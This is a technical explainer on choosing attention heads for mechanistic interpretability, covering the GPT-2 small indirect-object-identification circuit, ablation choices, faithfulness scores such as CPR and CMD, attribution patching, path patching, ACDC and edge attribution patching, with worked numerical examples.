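# Selecting attention heads to explain model behaviour: importance rankings, circuit-based selection and random baselines

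## What is being selected and how a selection is scored

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text as input, split into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. The model computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer has multiple attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. A small model has about a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands.

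Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer these networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers usually start from one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and one of their first jobs is to decide which heads to look at. They can score each head separately and take the best, follow the connections between heads, or search for a whole set at once. Whichever method they use, they then have to show that the chosen heads explain the behaviour, which requires a common way to score a selection.

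### What a head reads and writes

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The stream begins as an embedding (a vector representing the token and its position), and each component adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computing of its own, and a head in layer 2 can influence a head in layer 9 only through what it adds to the stream, either directly or through components in between. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits.

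The output of a head h at position i is

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j. Read it from the right. The matrix W_V extracts a small vector, the value, from each position. The attention weights A_ij, which sum to one, mix the values from position i and the positions before it. W_O then maps the mixture back to the full width of the stream, and the model adds it in at position i. The weights themselves come from two further matrices: one computes a query at position i, the other a key at each position j, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable. The query and key settle which positions a head draws from, and the value and output matrices settle what it carries over.

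Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution and to remove it while leaving the others in that layer unchanged. Heads in later layers, however, take the altered residual stream as input, and their outputs may change in response. The effect of removing two heads can therefore be far larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. These interactions cause much of the difficulty in selecting heads.

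Researchers represent the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output, and a directed edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its graph has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) reads the input and the 13 components of each of the nine layers before it, so 118 edges lead into it. The whole graph has 11,611 edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) counts the edges into each head's query, key and value separately, which gives 32,491.

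A circuit is a subgraph claimed to produce a given behaviour. One can specify it by its nodes or its edges. A change to a node's output reaches every later component, while a change to an edge reaches only the component at its far end. The budget, meaning how much of the model the selection may contain, is a number of heads or edges.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple procedure solves it by collecting the names, removing the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

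Their measure of success was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this measure cancels out any component that merely raises both names' logits equally, and that it is close to linear in the residual stream. A head's contribution to the difference is therefore about the same whatever the other heads are doing, whereas its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends heavily on what that probability was before. However, the difference can also rise because the logit of "John" has fallen, even if the logit of "Mary" has not risen, and simply damaging the model can cause this.

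Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, at each step looking for the heads that fed into the ones they had already found. They ended with 26 heads in seven roles.

| Role | Heads (layer.head) | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
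| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as the name movers do, but push the name's logit down |
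| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

They then kept these heads, replaced the output of all the others with averages, and measured again. The logit difference fell by 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

The 87% figure, the most quoted in the area, describes the 26 heads together with all twelve MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. When every MLP block after the first is knocked out, the logit difference drops to −1.1 and the model can no longer do the task. The size of the circuit depends on what is counted. It contains 18% of the model's heads, but it uses each head only at particular token positions, so it contains only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. The count of 26 depends partly on the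 2% effect threshold that Wang and colleagues used to admit backup name movers. They call this threshold arbitrary and note that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Later work often treats the 26 heads as the right answer when grading automatic methods, although a few people settled the list by hand.

### Replacing a component's output

Ablating a component, such as an attention head, means replacing its output with another value. The output can't simply be deleted because later layers take it as input. Three choices of replacement value are common.

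Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. It is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may rely on the head's average output as if it were a constant, so removing it can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. In every IOI sentence, one name occurs twice, so averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over the same templates filled with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about repetition.

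Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with the value it takes on one particular other input, such as the same sentence with the names changed. The advantage is that the replacement is always a value the component really produces on some text. The choice of the other input determines what is tested. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Values from "The Louvre is in" help to locate the components that process the landmark, while values from the Italian version of the same sentence help to locate those that detect the language. Components whose output is the same on both inputs don't show up, however much they contribute to the answer.

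None of the three is correct in general, and Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit can get very different scores under different ablations.

### Testing a set of heads

In the keep-only test, a researcher ablates everything outside the selected set and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues got their 87% this way. A good result shows that the set is sufficient under that ablation, but not that the intact model relies on only this set. For example, Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more accurate on this test than the 26-head circuit.

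So they added a second criterion, completeness: if one knocks the same heads out of the circuit and out of the whole model, the two should still score alike. The small circuit fails this quickly, because the full model has backups to fall back on and the small circuit has none. The 26 heads did well as long as Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole roles. When they searched greedily for the most damaging subsets, they found some that left circuit and model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Both circuits did about equally badly there. (A third criterion, minimality, has to do with passengers. For each of the 26 heads they could find some setting in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.)

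The removal test instead ablates only the selected set and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. A large loss shows that the model depends on those heads, but a small loss is harder to interpret because other heads can compensate. When all three name movers were ablated, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over much of their work. Taken at face value, that result would suggest that the heads that write the answer matter little. Heimersheim and Nanda call backup behaviour lossy, citing earlier work in which the compensation came to about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating the original head therefore often has a visible effect, but one much smaller than the head's actual contribution.

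Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value on a chosen other input, and it can run in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising, and warn against treating them as mirror images. Noising, which is the same as counterfactual ablation, runs the model on the original sentence and inserts values from the altered one. Denoising runs the model on the altered sentence, inserts the selected heads' values from the original, and checks whether the model predicts "Mary" again. Suppose a component C needs a signal from both A and B. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't recover it, since B is still wrong. If a signal from either A or B is enough, restoring A recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A has no effect because B still provides the signal. Name movers and their backups resemble this second case.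 A chain from duplicate-token head to S-inhibition head to name mover is closer to the first, since every head in it has to work.

Restoring values is also a weaker test of a set than it appears. A late head's value from the original run already reflects the effects of all the earlier heads, so restoring that one head may bring back the answer even if none of the earlier heads were selected. Miller and colleagues also note that the restored signal can pass through any later component, selected or not. In the keep-only test with edges, information from the original sentence can reach the output only through the circuit. This makes it the stricter test of whether a particular subgraph performs the task, and the scores below use it.

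### Faithfulness, and why one budget is not enough

Let m(C) be the average logit difference with everything outside circuit C ablated, m(full) that of the untouched model, and m(empty) that of the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between the last two that the circuit recovers:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

When f is 0, the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and when f is 1, it matches the full model. Subtracting m(empty) matters most with counterfactual ablation. If the counterfactual input swaps the two names, ablating everything makes the model prefer the wrong name, so m(empty) is negative. If m(full) is 4 and m(empty) is −4, a circuit with m(C) = 0 recovers half the difference between them, even though it prefers neither name. The 87% that Wang and colleagues report is the simpler ratio m(C)/m(full), which equals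 f only if m(empty) is zero.

A single value of f is hard to interpret without the size of the circuit, since selecting the entire model gives a value of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Comparing methods at one fixed size isn't enough either, because the ranking can depend on the size chosen. One method may be ahead at 1% of the edges and behind at 10%.

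Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, dealt with this by scoring the method over a whole range of sizes. Each method supplies a circuit C_k for ten values of k, the share of the model's edges that the circuit may contain, from 0.1% to 100%. (When a method selects heads, the benchmark converts them into edges.) They plot faithfulness against k and take two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best:

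CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the empty one 0, and a method has supplied circuits at three sizes in between.

| Share of edges | Logit difference | f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule takes each interval between neighbouring sizes and multiplies its width by the average of the values at its two ends. For CPR, the first interval gives 0.05 × (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.0125, and the other three give 0.105, 0.300 and 0.525. The sum is 0.9425, or about 0.94. The same steps on the last column give 0.0375 + 0.045 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.1375, so CMD is about 0.14. (That is slightly too high. Between 20% and 50% the curve crosses the line at 1, and the rule, which uses only the end points,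 misses the crossing.)

The example also shows that both scores give little weight to small circuits. Half the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, where nobody would call the result an explanation. If the method improved its smallest circuit from f = 0.5 to f = 0.9, a huge gain for anyone who wants something small enough to understand, CPR would rise only from 0.94 to 0.98. Seven of the benchmark's ten sizes are at or below 10% of the edges, but together they cover a tenth of the area. Two methods with nearly equal CPR or CMD may therefore differ a good deal at the sizes people study, so the curve is worth checking too.

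### How a circuit can outscore the model

At 50% of the edges, the example circuit has f = 1.1, which means it outperforms the full model. This is common in practice, and one reason in IOI is the negative name movers. These two heads lower the logit of the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues dropped both from their circuit, the remaining 24 heads reached a logit difference of 4.07, or 114% of the full model's 3.56. Any method that selects helpful components and leaves out harmful ones will also produce circuits that score above the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem in judging circuits, since a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance.

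This overshoot is also why there are two areas and not one. CPR counts it as a gain, which suits somebody looking for the components that promote a behaviour, while CMD counts it as an error, which suits somebody describing everything the model does on the task, including its hedging. CPR can be far above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark, in which one edge-scoring method got a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters. No single series of circuits could produce both numbers, because CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. The method must have supplied two different selections, presumably the edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest scores of either sign for CMD. A method's good CPR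 and good CMD may therefore come from different circuits.

### Better than what?

A faithfulness of 0.9 at 20% of the edges is hard to judge without knowing how another selection of that size would have scored. Random selections provide an obvious baseline, and importance rankings do not always beat it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares several rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small on six tasks, including IOI, and plots them beside a band for random orderings. A ranking by magnitude stayed close to that band, while a ranking by direction was within it or worse than it over most budgets on four of the six tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares five selection rules at fixed budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 heads, and for each budget draws 30 random sets from each of three differently constructed pools.

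Some of these rules score each head by itself, which takes little compute and is easy to explain. Others use the connections between heads, on the reasoning that a duplicate-token head matters only because an S-inhibition head uses its output, which scoring each head alone may miss. This takes more compute and sounds more like an account of how the model works. At a given budget, does using the connections find a better set of heads than ranking heads individually, and how far is each method from chance?

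## Ranking heads one at a time by importance

The simplest way to choose heads is to score each one for how much it matters to the behaviour, sort the heads by score and keep the top k. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a full ranking needs 144 scores, whereas testing every possible set of 12 heads would take about 10^17 tests. The ranking avoids those tests by assuming that the heads that matter most individually also make the best set, which is often false.

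### Origins in head pruning

Head rankings come from work on shrinking networks. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model one at a time by replacing each head's output with zeros. They measured the effect with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. The encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had 96 heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to BLEU for only 8 of them, and in half of those cases the score went up.

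They then removed heads cumulatively, least important first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model before quality noticeably suffered, and about 40% in BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell sharply when they removed more, even though almost any encoder head could be removed by itself without much harm.

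Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully shut. The models and languages differ from those of Michel and colleagues, but more importantly, the remaining heads could adapt. Michel and colleagues measured how much a finished network relies on each head with all the others fixed, whereas Voita and colleagues measured how many heads a network needs after the remaining ones have had a chance to adapt. The first measurement is more useful for explaining a trained model, because a head still does its job in that model even if other heads could learn to do it.

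### Scores from ablation, patching and direct attribution

Let a be a head's output on the original sentence, a′ the value that replaces it, and m the logit difference, with everything after the head recomputed. The importance of head h is then the loss that the replacement causes:

s(h) = m(a) − m(a′)

A positive score means that the head supports the right answer. The method is single-head ablation when a′ is zeros or an average, and activation patching in the noising direction when a′ is the head's value on another input. Both take one forward pass (one run of the model) per head and prompt. This requires little compute in GPT-2 small, but the amount grows quickly for larger models and finer detail. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes.

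There is no agreed way to rank heads by importance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) describes many variants of activation patching and little consensus on which choices to make. Removing one head also often has so small an effect that noise determines much of the ranking. Michel and colleagues got better results when they pruned by a gradient-based score than by the measured effect of removing each head. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) likewise reports that ranking heads by their effect on accuracy did much worse than ranking them by an attribution score. Ranking by logit difference should be less affected by noise, because it captures changes too small to flip an answer, which accuracy misses.

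Direct logit attribution leaves the model undisturbed. The final residual stream is a sum of everything that the components have written, and the logits are nearly a linear function of it, so one can read off each head's share:

s_direct(h) = (u_Mary − u_John) · a_end

Here a_end is the head's output at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the directions in the stream that the final matrix uses to compute the logits for the two names. The model rescales the stream just before this step, so the calculation uses the scale from the intact run. One forward pass is enough to score every head. Because nothing is ablated, the backup heads don't compensate for the name movers, and the name movers' scores reflect their full output.

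The drawback of ranking by direct attribution is that it omits a head's effects through other heads. Duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", and that information can reach the output only if a later head moves it to the last position. S-inhibition heads write at the last position, but their signal changes where the name movers attend and need not favour either name directly. The ranking therefore tends to find the heads in the last step of a circuit and miss those in earlier steps.

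### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a way to estimate every patch from the same few runs. Treat m as a function of one head's output a, a list of numbers. The gradient ∇m(a) gives the rate at which m changes with each of those numbers. If a′ is not too far from a, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

and putting this into the definition of the score gives

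s(h) = m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇m(a)

Suppose the head's output has two numbers, (2, 1) on the original sentence and (0, 3) on the altered one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The estimated score is 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.1) = 1.2.

One forward pass on each sentence gives a and a′. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when training a network, then gives ∇m for all the heads at once. The method therefore takes three passes however many heads there are. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so patching takes some 30,000 times as much compute in the GPT-2 XL example. He takes the gradient on the altered sentence and estimates the effect of restoring clean values, but the derivation also works in the other direction.

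Michel and colleagues used a version of this estimate in 2019, before the method had its name. If a′ is zero, the estimate becomes a · ∇m(a). Their score is the absolute value of this quantity, with the model's loss as m instead of the logit difference.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces such as head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates, then checking them by real patching. Overrating an unimportant head only adds an extra check, but an important head that wrongly scores near zero may never be checked. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways that important heads can get such low scores.

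Saturation is one reason attribution patching can underestimate a head's importance. The softmax function turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, and it flattens when one weight is close to 1. Suppose that a later head puts weight w = 1/(1 + e^−z) on "Mary", that the logit difference equals w, and that the head under study sets z to 6 on the original sentence and −2 on the altered one. Patching lowers w from 0.998 to 0.119, a loss of 0.878. But the slope at z = 6 is only 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in z and estimates a loss of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is about 44 times too small. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. To correct them, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the linear approximation only for the steps after that.

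The gradient-based approximation can also fail when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.00 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.90 through later components, so its true effect is 0.10. If the approximation estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass per layer.

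Integrated gradients deal with saturation more generally by taking the gradient at several points between the two values, and not only at one end. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied the idea to the edges of the computational graph. For a head, with N points at fractions t_i of the way from a′ to a, it reads

s_IG(h) = (a − a′) · (1/N) Σ_i ∇m(a′ + t_i (a − a′))

In the saturation example, five evenly spaced points give 0.887, close to the true 0.878. As N grows, the estimate converges on m(a) − m(a′), the activation patching score. Following this path separately for each head would take more compute than patching the heads directly, so practical versions share the runs among all components. This restores the speed, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to converge on the patching score. Even a perfect estimate would have all the faults of that score.

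### Heads that lower the right answer

Ablating a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so the head's importance score is negative. Sorting by signed score puts it at the bottom of the ranking, so it isn't selected until the budget covers nearly the whole model, while sorting by absolute score puts it near the top.

Ranking by signed or absolute score can change the result a great deal at small budgets. If three heads have additive effects of +3, +1 and −2, the full model scores 2. The top two heads by signed score (+3 and +1) score 4 together, twice the full model's score. The top two by absolute score (+3 and −2) score 1, half the full model's score. Signed scores therefore suit CPR, which rewards overshoot, and absolute scores suit CMD, which penalises it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues,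 2025) follows Mueller and colleagues in ranking by absolute value when computing CMD.

The ranking also depends on whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. A head that adds 2 on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it affects every answer. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value on each example first, and Kramár and colleagues do the same for each pair of prompts. However, this also stops noise from cancelling out, so heads with small random effects score above zero.

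### Redundant heads and heads that need each other

Suppose two heads, A and B, together account for 4 points of logit difference. The table shows three ways they might do this. Its last two columns give each head's score from corrupting it alone (noising) and from restoring it alone (denoising).

| | Both work | Only one works | Neither works | Score of each head, noising | Score of each head, denoising |
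|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either head is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AND: both heads are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Adder: each does half | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The joint effect of the pair is 4 in every row, but the single scores add up to 4 only for the adder. For the OR pair they add up to 0 under noising and 8 under denoising, and for the AND pair they add up to 8 under noising and 0 under denoising. The name "adder" comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues.

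Adding two minor heads, C and D, which contribute 0.5 and 0.3 regardless of the others, brings the full model's score to 4.8. The budget is two heads. If A and B form an OR pair, a noising ranking selects C and D and keeps 0.8 of the 4.8 points, or 17%. A denoising ranking selects A and B and keeps 83%, although A and C would have kept 94%. If A and B form an AND pair, noising correctly selects both, while denoising selects C and D. With a budget of one head, however, noising selects A or B, and C would have been a better choice because neither A nor B contributes anything without the other.

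A gradient is no help with the OR pair. Edin and colleagues borrow an analogy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality: two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and since either shot would have killed him, holding back one soldier at a time makes both look innocent. They show that the same thing happens inside a single attention head. If a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, suppressing the score of either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. With w_j for the attention weights, and g_j for the rate at which the model's output changes with w_j, the gradient with respect to the score of position j is

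w_j Σ_k w_k (g_j − g_k)

which is zero here, because the two positions that receive any weight have equal g. Any earlier head that acts through those scores gets too little credit as a result.

Where components multiply each other's signals, the error is in the opposite direction, and the gradient estimate is too large. In another of their examples, an input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 4 and 5 to give a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product to zero, so the true effect is 180. The gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full effect twice, once through the query and once through the key.

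Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires only when both words are present. Corrupting one component at a time shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. If components are instead restored one at a time (denoising), only the neuron brings back "Prize", because restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted. Denoising therefore favours components late in the circuit.

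The IOI name movers and their backups behave like a leaky OR gate. If a name mover adds 3 points and its backups compensate for 70% of the loss, noising gives the name mover a score of 0.9. Denoising should rank it higher, because restoring its clean output in a corrupted run directly restores the right name. The backups fit the OR pattern less well. In the table's OR row, both heads carry the signal in a clean run, but the backups that Wang and colleagues found normally don't, so corrupting or restoring one of them has little effect. Their role appears only when the name movers are ablated too, so a procedure that changes one head at a time misses them.

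Chen and colleagues looked for all three patterns among the edges of GPT-2 small. They found one circuit by noising and another of about equal size by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and adder if it appeared in both. Then they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. On IOI, removing one OR edge changed the output little. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second adder edge clearly increased the damage. Part of this result follows almost automatically from the labelling, since they call an edge OR when corrupting it alone seems not to matter. However, the labels do match the heads' known roles. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

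One practical response is to score every component in both directions. When Chen and colleagues did this for three circuit-finding methods, removing the combined circuits reduced task performance more than removing noising circuits with the same number of edges, and the gap was widest for the gradient-based method. In the keep-only test, the combined circuits did about as well as the noising ones. Scoring in both directions catches redundant components that noising alone would miss, but it doesn't choose between them, so a small selection may still include two heads that do the same job.

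### Joint ablation in video transformers

A more radical change is to score a head while other heads are also removed. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) did this in *Beyond Head Importance*, using four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with averages, trained a linear classifier on the model's remaining output, and recorded how far the classifier's accuracy fell. A head's importance is the average fall across the roughly 750 trials that removed it.

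This helps with redundant pairs but not with large redundant groups. If A and B form an OR pair worth 4 points, B is also missing in about a quarter of the trials that remove A, so A's average loss is about 1 instead of 0. An irrelevant head would get about 0.25, because some trials that remove it also remove both A and B. If eight heads are interchangeable, only about one in 20,000 trials that remove a given head also remove the other seven.

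The ranking worked by the usual standards. Yang and colleagues ranked heads by their importance for recognising actions, then removed them cumulatively from either end of the ranking. In V-JEPA, the model they studied most closely, they could remove about half of the heads from the bottom with little effect on any of four tasks, but accuracy dropped quickly when they started from the top. Removing the top quarter lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points on action recognition and by between 19 and 31 on the other three tasks. Removing the bottom quarter slightly improved accuracy on all four.

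Yang and colleagues also sorted the heads by how far across the image they attend on average, which is not directly related to accuracy. Removing the quarter with the shortest range caused a drop of 43.6 points, over nine points more than removing the quarter with the highest importance. The overlap between short-range and important heads was too small to explain the difference. In two of the other models, removing short-range heads also did more damage on action recognition than removing the top-ranked ones, and in the last model the damage was comparable.

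These tests remove heads from vision models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models or to the keep-only test. The classifier is also retrained after every ablation, so the accuracies measure what information remains in the model's output, not how the model would behave with its original classifier. Still, the result counts against importance rankings, because the score that performed worse was computed from thousands of joint ablations on the same task.

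Yang and colleagues attribute the result to short-range heads passing information on from layer to layer. They kept only the shortest-range or the longest-range half of V-JEPA's heads, slightly changed the representation at the centre of the image, and measured the response at its edges. The response was stronger with the long-range heads in the early layers, but stronger with the short-range heads in deeper layers, even though each short-range head moves information only a small distance.

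## Selecting heads through their connections

Circuit-based selection scores the connections between components instead of scoring each head by itself. The usual procedure scores every edge in the computational graph, then chooses edges that form a connected subgraph from the input to the output. The selected heads are the ones in that subgraph.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. Path patching changes it for one chosen receiver, and so tests whether that receiver uses it. Wang and colleagues developed the technique to find the IOI circuit. To test the path from a head h to a receiver R, one takes these steps:

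1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give h its output from the altered sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Store what now arrives at R.
3. Run the original sentence once more with R's input set to the stored value. Let everything after R respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

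Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from h to R through another head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so a "direct" path here can include MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver and used sentences with three unrelated names as the altered inputs. Patching three heads, the name movers, greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching two others, the negative name movers, raised it. Next they asked which heads the name movers depend on. The name movers' values seemed only to copy names, and their keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to carry much information about the repetition, so they patched paths into the queries. Patching four heads this way lowered the logit difference, and they called these the S-inhibition heads.

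*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the technique into a general way of stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this version handles any number of paths and treats the network as an arbitrary computational graph. However, there are too many paths to test them all. A path through GPT-2 small can use at most one head per layer and can include or skip each MLP block, which makes 26 options per layer and about 10^17 paths. Wang and colleagues therefore had to decide at each step which receiver to examine next. Automatic methods avoid both problems by scoring the model's edges, which number only about 32,000.

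### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph G as the current circuit H and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node v it tries to cut the edge from every node w that v reads. Cutting an edge means giving v the value that w takes on the altered sentence. The cut becomes permanent if

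D(G ‖ H without w→v) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The size isn't known in advance, so anyone who needs a circuit of a certain size has to try several thresholds.

Unlike an importance ranking, ACDC leaves earlier cuts in place while it tests the next edge. With an OR pair, for example, a noising ranking may drop both heads. ACDC cuts the edge from whichever head it tests first and must then keep the other, so it keeps exactly one. This is efficient when only a few heads can be selected, but the circuit leaves out a head that the model uses. Which head is kept also depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first,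 which would favour keeping the earlier or lower-numbered head. They report one case in which the order changed their results.

ACDC's best-known example is the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found, and these covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. It was less reliable on other tasks. On two tiny transformers, each built by other researchers to run a known algorithm, it did badly when it replaced activations with values from altered inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On IOI, it did worse with the logit difference than with the divergence.

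ACDC also needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. For GPT-2 small, that means tens of thousands of passes over all the prompts, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### Edge attribution patching

The gradient approximation that replaces patching for heads also works for edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from u to v as

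s(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ∇_v m

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs on the original and altered sentences, and ∇_v m is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input. As with heads, three passes are enough for the whole graph. They average the scores over pairs of sentences, take absolute values and keep the k highest.

The gradient at a head's output is the sum of the gradients at the inputs of everything that reads it, so the signed scores of all the edges leaving the head add up to its attribution patching score. The head from the earlier example, which adds 1.00 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.90 through later components, scores only 0.10 as a head. Its edge to the output scores 1.00, which puts that edge near the top of a ranking of edges. However, the gradient at the head's input still combines the two effects, so the edges leading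 into it get low scores, and a selection may include the head without anything that feeds it.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated scores correlated weakly with those from real patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the true effects. Edge attribution still recovered manually found circuits about as well as ACDC did. Syed and colleagues suggest using it to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on what remains. This combination did better on the documentation task than edge attribution alone.

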